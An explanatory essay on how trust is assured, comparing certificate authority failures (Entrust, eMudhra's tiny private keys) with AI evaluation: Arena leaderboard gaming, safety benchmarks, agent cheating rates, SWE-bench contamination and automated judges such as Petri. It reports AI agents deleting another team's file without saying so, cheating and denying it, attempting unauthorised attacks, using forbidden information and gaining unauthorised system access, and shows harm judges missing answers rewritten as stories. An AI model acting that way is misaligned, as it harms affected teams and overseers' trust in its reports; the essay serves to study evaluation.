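In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's president, Todd Wilkinson (2024), accepts much of the criticism. He says that Entrust misread the rules and that its attempt to fix this produced further faulty certificates, which he calls "non-security related". The rules require an authority to revoke faulty certificates within five days, but Entrust had let customers keep theirs for longer. Wilkinson also concedes that fully keeping its earlier promises could have helped Entrust prevent these incidents.

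The argument for expelling a company over paperwork errors that hurt nobody is that users can't inspect an authority's operations, so its handling of small faults is the best available evidence of how it would handle a dangerous one. An authority that won't inconvenience its customers over a harmless mistake may also hesitate to do so after a break-in.

Chrome also found a gentler way to remove Entrust. It kept accepting certificates first logged by 11 November 2024 until they expired, and rejected later ones by default, so sites could switch to another authority at their next renewal. The cut-off depended on a timestamp from an independent public log, so Entrust could not have evaded it by backdating certificates. Google (2025) announced the removal of two more authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, for patterns of concerning behaviour over the previous year. *Déjà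 Vu in the WebPKI*, a commentary on that announcement, gives the cut-off date as 31 July 2025.

### eMudhra, 2026

The most telling recent failure was at eMudhra, one of the few Indian authorities that the major browsers accepted. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for signing software. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains that a private key of this type is a whole number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a particular curve and the multiplication follows special rules. Anyone who knows *d* can compute the public key, but working backwards to *d* is impractical as long as *d* is a random number of about 115 digits.

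The eight eMudhra private keys were all numbers below 256, including 4, 56 and 115. Helme found them by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which took less than a second on a laptop. Anyone who did the same could have forged certificates for any website.

eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of the procedure for creating the keys, and said the weakness had gone unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). The certificates looked normal because 4 × *G* is a valid public key, so somebody had to try small numbers as private keys to discover the problem.

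Hanno Böck's *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026) describes how badkeys, a tool Böck develops to detect weak keys, nearly found the keys earlier. In November 2025 a contributor suggested checking for small private keys of this kind. Böck already had a script that generated private keys up to 16, and regularly scanned a collection that included every authority's certificates. Adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have caught a private key of 4, but Böck looked for a more elegant method and got caught up in other work. On 17 October 2026 an outside researcher known as Wayne reported the keys after finding them with a different tool.

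So an auditor didn't raise the public alarm in any of these four cases. Audits can still be useful, because the public doesn't hear about it when one keeps a bad applicant off the list or gets a fault fixed early. But an audit that mainly confirms that staff followed their procedure will miss a fault in the procedure itself. eMudhra's auditors could have found the fault in its procedure with a test that takes under a second, if anyone had thought to include it.

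Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same evening. eMudhra revoked them within 14 hours and soon announced that it would leave the business, which brought in 1% of its revenue. The inquiry continued, and Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced a cut-off for the company's remaining root because eMudhra had not shown convincingly that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of eMudhra's authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

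### Public logs of every certificate

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that makes forgeries visible. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, and the authority embeds the receipts in the finished certificate. The main browsers refuse certificates without these receipts. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, or pay a service to watch the logs for them.

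If the logs had existed when DigiNotar was breached, browsers that required receipts would have rejected a forged Google certificate without them, and one with receipts would have appeared in a log where Google could see it. The logs also gave some reassurance about eMudhra. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that they contain no certificates from the weak keys, so nobody can have used those keys against a browser that enforces logging.

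But a log records a certificate and does not check whether it is legitimate. Only the domain's owner can recognise a forgery, and only if the owner is monitoring the logs. An attacker may already be using the certificate by then. Helme also points out that most software other than browsers ignores the logs. Programming languages, download tools and automated build and installation systems commonly keep their own lists of roots and don't check for revocations either. Nobody knows whether an attacker used eMudhra's keys against such software.

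Publishing material for inspection also doesn't mean anyone will inspect it. eMudhra's public keys, and in effect the private keys too, were open to view for 18 months.

### Checks from several places, and shorter lifetimes

When a certificate authority checks over the internet that an applicant controls a domain, an attacker can deceive it by diverting the traffic. The industry's rules therefore require the authority to repeat the check from several network locations. An attacker who controls the route near one location usually won't control the routes near the others, so the results will disagree.

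This catches local diversions but not an attacker who has taken over the domain at its source, since every location will then receive the same false answer. In October 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that hackers had hijacked three country-code domains, the national endings of web addresses, and that counterfeit certificates for major services had followed. Extra checks would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder either, who issued certificates from inside the company without having to pass a check.

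Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when other safeguards fail, because software rejects an expired certificate even if it never checks for revocation. The CA/Browser Forum voted in 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

Even a 47-day limit gives an attacker time to use a forged certificate. If the forged Google certificate dated from 10 July, the day of the first successful forgery, it would have expired under that limit on 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked it. The limit also doesn't apply to the authorities' own certificates, only to those of websites. eMudhra's eight intermediate certificates were not due to expire until April 2040.

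### Public incident reports

When an authority breaks a rule, it must publicly explain what happened, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can ask questions. Outsiders can use these reports to see a pattern that no single incident would reveal, and Google relied on them in its case against Entrust. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the thread on the weak keys, had 124 followers within about three weeks.

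The reports can't cover problems that an authority doesn't know about, as with eMudhra, or chooses not to disclose. They may also make a candid authority look worse than a secretive one, although Google tries to counter this by considering how an authority responds to errors as well as how often it makes them.

The strict rules behind the reports burden people who did nothing wrong. *Compliance Update* (2026), a notice from the authority SSL.com, says the company had to revoke certificates in April 2026 because it had not run the checks from several locations exactly as the rules require, even though the checks had succeeded and there was no sign of a wrong result. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told site administrators that their supplier had broken its own certificate policy twice, and that some who had just replaced their certificates would have to replace them again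 within days.

This constantly tempts certificate authorities, including large ones, to be lenient with customers. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* report, Microsoft's authority admits missing the five-day deadline. A commenter immediately compared it with Entrust.

### Removal by browser makers

The other remedies have force because browser makers can withdraw their trust in an authority. They can now block particular keys within hours, reject certificates issued after a certain date, or delete a root altogether. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the compromised keys, which covered every certificate that used them, and that users did not have to restart the browser. If Chrome had blocked only eMudhra's root, it would still have trusted the keys through another authority, Sectigo,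 which had also signed certificates for the same eight keys.

Removing a certificate authority protects only the software that follows the browser maker's decision. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products contain their own lists of trusted roots, and that most organisations have no inventory of these lists. Each product may need a separate update, and forgotten devices may never get one. Removal also hurts bystanders. After the eMudhra decisions, users reported to Mozilla that two Indian government sites would not load.

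It also depends on the judgement of a few companies. Microsoft maintains a list of trusted authorities and also runs its own authority, so it helps set the penalty for a fault it has also committed. Anyone can read the evidence and the arguments, which limits the abuse of this power, but the browser makers still make the final decision.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The web's remedies work as well as they do partly because authorities vouch only for a simple fact, that a key belongs to the holder of a web address. When an authority gets this wrong, the real owner knows for certain and has a strong reason to complain. The proof can be just as clear when the problem is with the authority's own keys. Wayne signed a short message with each of eMudhra's eight private keys, and anyone could verify from the signatures that the signer had the keys.

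"Safe" isn't definite in this way, and two doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to a patient was acceptable. AI testing also has no equivalent of the domain's owner, since a wrong pass suits both the developer and the buyer. A public log of AI test results would let people read the verdicts, but nobody could tell at a glance that one was false, as a domain's owner can with a certificate.

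A certificate authority's check can be accurate and still not test what users care about, though this problem is less common than in AI evaluations, where it is constant. The hijackers of the three country-code domains apparently controlled the addresses when the authorities checked, so the checks may have correctly confirmed control even though that no longer matched what users cared about.

Enforcement differs even more. A browser checks a website's certificate at every connection and automatically rejects any it doesn't trust. A handful of companies control the lists of trusted authorities for billions of users. They can remove an authority without asking those users, and the affected websites can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, often the same day. In AI, hospitals, councils and companies each decide for themselves which test results to accept, so if a leaderboard or an auditor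 turned out to be unreliable, no one could make them all stop relying on it.

AI assurance has the same weakness when buyers accept a report from any recognised auditor. A developer with something to hide can then look for the least demanding auditor, just as a forger looks for the most careless certificate authority.

The Entrust case probably transfers best to AI assurance, because Google could judge Entrust without showing that any particular certificate had harmed someone. Google looked at whether Entrust reported its errors promptly, understood their causes and kept its promises. People can ask the same questions about an AI checker without first agreeing on what "safe" means.

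## What happens to a leaderboard once companies advertise with it?

Companies often cite a new model's rank on a public leaderboard when they announce it. A high rank brings attention and customers, so companies have a reason to pursue the rank itself. This creates the danger described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers.

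### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company called Arena. In each contest, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would flatter models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating skill from paired contests. It gives each competitor *i* a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is:

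P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three battles out of four. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

The method can compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it assumes that each rating is a fair estimate of one model's strength and that the questions stay much the same over time.

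A high rank means that visitors liked a model's answers, not that the answers were correct. Visitors asking for medical advice, for example, often couldn't judge whether they were. Their questions also reflect their own interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

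Arena became popular because older multiple-choice tests no longer resembled the way people used chatbots. A Google model took first place on its leaderboard on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that one company could take first place twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

### Llama 4

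In early April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on the leaderboard. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they found Maverick no better than models ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that was not available to users.

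Arena responded with a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd. Voters may have judged the customised version well, but it wasn't the version Meta was releasing.

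*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. Its data covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing in secret, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and one to the start-up Reka. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The method is approximate, since a model can name the wrong maker.

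Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of these variants, so a company could test many, keep the best and withdraw the rest. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could test models privately.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles.

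Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants, which suggests the existing one had not made this plain.

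### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each depends on a limited number of votes. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, with no ties, it works out on Arena's scale as roughly:

standard error ≈ 347 ÷ √(number of votes)

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. A company that publishes only its best score will tend to publish a lucky one, and the more variants it tests, the luckier that score will be. The table shows the average advantage when every variant has 1,000 votes and all are equally good.

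| Variants tested | Best score above the true value, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few variants. A limit of three at a time, which Singh and colleagues suggested, would still leave an advantage of about 9 points.

They also tried it on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of any difference. Arena was right, and the gap had to be luck because the copies were identical. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own.

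The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation, reporting about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the 100-point figure depended on how much variation they chose to simulate. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14, so Arena's estimate looks roughly right for the effect of luck alone.

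Arena also argued that the luck fades as new votes come in. An advantage of 22 points shrinks to about 7 when 2,000 new votes are added to the original 1,000, and it disappears if Arena discards the original votes. But by then the company will have announced the launch, and few readers will check later whether the model kept its place.

Arena's best argument is that variants usually differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another Cohere model that were good at slightly different things. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Choosing the better of two such versions can be a real improvement.

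To include real differences between the variants in the calculation, suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the chance error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(11² + 11²), or about 15.6, and the best of 27 will on average score 31 points above the average variant. Half of that gain comes from real differences and the rest from luck. If the variants differ more, a larger share of the gain is real.

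"Real" here means only that the variant would keep winning votes at Arena. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". It is positive for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot, but a hospital needs correct answers, and voters may prefer a wrong answer that is friendlier or more confident.

### Who gets the users' questions

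A company can usually see the question when its model takes part in a battle. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models.

Companies testing many variants collected more data. Arena also selected some models for battles far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

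Arena also objected to a claim that open models made up less than 9% of the total, because this left out well-known downloadable models such as Llama. It put the correct figure at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total for the paper's two open categories.

The data is useful partly because some questions recur. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They then compared each with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using an automated judge instead of human voters. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

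| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but the models' general knowledge did not improve. They had become better at answering questions typical of Arena, but apparently not at much else.

Arena rejected the 112% figure as a measure of what would happen on its own leaderboard, because no human had voted. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models that developers built in the ordinary way, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps, but not how many places a model would gain on Arena's leaderboard.

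The researchers also found a problem with how Arena retired models. It publicly listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions asked while it was active, and the mix of questions changed over time. Questions in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would never have got credit for that skill. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

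### Arena's rules now

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, addresses what happened in the Llama 4 case. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A company may show a model on Arena shortly before release but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

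When a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models and says it adjusts its calculation so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or withhold the score.

But companies can still test several variants of an unreleased model, with no fixed limit, and Arena gives them the results privately. It also gives them the conversations to help them improve their models. The policy doesn't require Arena to publish every variant's score, which was Singh and colleagues' main request. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a new entry was a company's only attempt or its best of 27.

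### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Companies also advertise with safety scores, which can mislead in another way. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used that term for presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety, and tested how easily this could happen.

For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general ability score. They used a statistical method to weight the tests so that the combined score best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed their general ability scores.

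Scores on some safety tests closely followed models' general ability. For well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that safety scores and ability put models in exactly the same order. A developer could therefore climb these safety rankings by building a more capable model. Resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules) was much less closely related to ability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models did worse.

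A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If a larger model tells fewer falsehoods, its users benefit, whether or not anyone at the company was working on safety. The correlation matters when the company cites the score as evidence of its safety work, or when a government uses the score to decide whether that work is keeping pace. Scores that rise with ability will also make each new generation of models look safer, even as the risks that come with greater ability grow.

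Newer safety tests often look at what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave, and those results are harder to improve just by making the model more knowledgeable. A particular test may still depend on general ability, and anyone can repeat the check by comparing models' results on it with their general scores.

### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and the one that drew the most press coverage measures how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and editing files.

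Cheating here means taking a shortcut that makes a task look finished, or finishing it in a way that defeats its purpose or goes beyond what is allowed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

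Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 such scenarios and ran each version of a scenario five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

A difference as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to nearby models could easily change if Gray Swan ran the tests again.

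The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20%. Gray Swan publishes more detailed results, so a careful buyer can check for this, but an advertisement would probably give only the average.

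The table lists some claims that a company with a low rate might like to make.

| Possible advertisement | Why the result doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| "Our agent cheats on fewer than 1% of jobs" | Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios, and a customer's jobs will be different |
| "Our agent cheats less than our closest rival's" | The gap may be smaller than the margin of error |
| "We make the safest agent" | The benchmark covers one kind of misconduct, and other tests put the models in a different order |
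| "Gray Swan has found our agent safe" | Gray Swan reports a rate and sets no pass mark |

The ranking of models changes from one test to another. In tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack a model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other settings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier model in the Astra line attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors.

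*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in another AISI study, all five models given a set of cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This need not contradict the tracker, because a model that cheats in only 1% of runs will also count as having cheated if the testers run it often enough. The two results measure different things, and a company and its critics could each quote the one that suits them.

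Press coverage had already begun to drop the conditions. Faisal wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios", which is impossible because one scenario out of 25 is 4%. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are "far less likely to cheat" on complex tasks. The headline attributes this to a report but doesn't mention that the tasks came from 25 scenarios.

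Gray Swan has taken some precautions that Arena lacked in 2025. It says it tests each new release itself and publishes every result, so a developer shouldn't be able to withdraw a bad score from the tracker. It also keeps the test items private and pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. That could do a lot of good if developers respond by making their agents behave better in general. But they could also learn what kinds of scenario Gray Swan favours and train for those, as Cohere's researchers did with Arena's questions. The published rate would fall either way, so someone would need to test the agents on tasks unlike Gray Swan's to find out which had happened.

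### The end of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also become less useful over time. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check its solution.

Some of the tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers began reporting their scores on it with most major releases. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it, for two reasons.

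The first was that many of the tests were still faulty. OpenAI took the 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

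The 59.4% applies only to problems that had been difficult for a model, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model can't pass those honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that the test material was in a model's training data. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the hidden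 tests required and that came from the project's later release notes.

Faulty tests make a model look worse at programming than it is, and contamination makes it look better. The combination is especially misleading near the top of the scale, where a model can gain the last few points most easily by remembering the answers. A higher score there is evidence of exposure to the benchmark as much as of skill, and a buyer can't separate the two.

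The engineers who chose the 500 problems in 2024 reviewed them carefully but still missed many faulty tests, and no review could have kept public solutions out of later training data. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it still found signs of contamination, but fewer and milder ones.

Other benchmarks for agents have a more basic fault: they award points for tasks the agent hasn't solved. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that agents have reached nearly perfect scores this way. They see a particular difficulty in security tests, where the skill being tested is also the skill an agent needs to defeat the test. NIST searched records of its own past evaluations and found that agents had sometimes earned credit by using information they should not have had. People confirmed each reported case, but NIST warns that its search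 may have missed others. A score alone can't reveal such cases, so someone has to read what the agent did.

Old benchmarks can also stay in use long after they stop being informative. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers used some datasets on computer break-ins for more than a decade, though they were obsolete within two years. OpenAI could only ask other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The research group Epoch AI kept its results page for the benchmark but put the label "Flawed" beside the name.

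## How reliable are the AI models that grade other AI models for safety?

Testers now produce far more transcripts than people can read, so automated judges do most of the reading. When a judge has a blind spot, every score it gives can be wrong in the same way, and the error isn't visible in the scores. Petri, a testing tool Anthropic released in October 2025, shows how widely people can come to rely on such judges.

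### How Petri works

Petri uses three AI models. The *target* is the model under test, the *auditor* simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with, and the *judge* scores the finished conversation.

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to explore, such as an office assistant finding evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files. The auditor plans an approach and writes the target's starting instructions. It invents tools for the target, such as an email account, and makes up the results when the target uses them. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception and self-preservation, so researchers can find the transcripts most worth reading.

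In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and said Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. These assessments look for signs that a model deceives people or pursues aims its developer didn't intend. AISI used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, AISI later made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

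In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs also hosts Inspect, the general testing framework on which AISI has built much of its own software. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral. After the transfer, a company with models to sell no longer controls the code, but Anthropic still runs Petri on its own models and decides what to publish.

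### What Petri's users share

Two organisations that both use Petri may run nearly the same test, or tests that share little beyond the program, depending on whether they also use the same judge model and seed instructions.

Sharing the software is the least worrying kind of sharing. A bug that cut off the end of long transcripts would affect everyone's results, but the code is open, so anyone can look for the bug, and a single fix would correct it for everyone. Petri's users can also choose which model acts as the judge.

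If a shared judge model tends to overlook a certain kind of harm, everyone who uses it will overlook that harm too, and reading Petri's code won't reveal the problem. Similarly, everyone who uses the same seed instructions will fail to test whatever those instructions leave out. Petri's standard set of instructions is also public, so a developer could train a model on it, deliberately or not.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each target model in 362 conversations, using 181 seed instructions with each of two auditor models. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every conversation, producing 1,086 scores per target. Using three judges dilutes any favouritism towards a company's own models, but not the mistakes that all three make. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the models tested.

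Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because a model's average score depends on how many of the chosen scenarios tend to elicit misbehavior from any model. The scores therefore don't show how often a model will misbehave in real use. Comparisons are also fair only if the judges make the same mistakes about every model.

### The case for automated judges

The strongest argument for automated judges is that they can review far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 770 working years to review them. The search found the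 four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Anthropic needed two attempts to find those four incidents. An earlier automated search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had internet access. The company noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and one of them contained the fourth incident.

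Automated judging is also easier to repeat than human judging. A laboratory can run the same judge with the same settings on last year's transcripts, whereas human readers get tired and the members of a team change. In Petri, only the scoring can be repeated this way. The auditor invents a new environment for each run, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out.

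Human labels also take a lot of work to produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used only 100 of the 400 harmful requests in a standard set, because people could not have labelled enough answers to all 400 to give reliable results. With Petri, by contrast, a researcher can try out an idea about a model with a few minutes of hands-on work.

AI judges are better suited to finding problems than to measuring them. When a judge picks out transcripts for people to read, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a real discovery is useful even if the judge missed many others. But once a developer publishes an average of the judge's scores, nobody rereads the transcripts behind it, and every false alarm and missed harm affects the result.

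### The same answer in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way an answer is written affects an AI judge's verdict. The researchers took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether an answer was harmful.

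They then gave all the versions to four freely available judges, each trained to recognise harmful text. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge labelled as safe.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

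The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful answers when they read like stories, even though nobody had tried to trick it. Its miss rate rose by 24 percentage points. Bullet points made almost no difference to any of the judges. LLaMA Guard 3 did not miss more harmful answers in any style, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18% on story-like answers.

With only 50 harmful answers, the rise of 0.24 amounts to 12 answers, so its exact size is uncertain. But the effect matters for comparing models because they differ in style. A chatty model that often sets a scene could get a better safety score than a terse one that provides the same information.

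### Judges checked against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges under harder conditions. The researchers sent harmful requests to four models, both directly and through several known methods of bypassing safeguards. One judge flagged the answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers on a five-point scale, and answers that at least partly complied with the request counted as harmful. On a sample of 90 answers, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time.

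People judged only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, to be harmful. Four other judges, tested on a selection in which half the answers were harmful, scored only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

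The title exaggerates what this means for everyday use. Every harmless answer in the test had already fooled one judge, so the set left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up most of the answers in many safety tests. A judge could do badly on this set and still grade most answers correctly in everyday use. Some of the disagreement may also come from definitions, since a judge that counts only full compliance will disagree with people who also count partial compliance.

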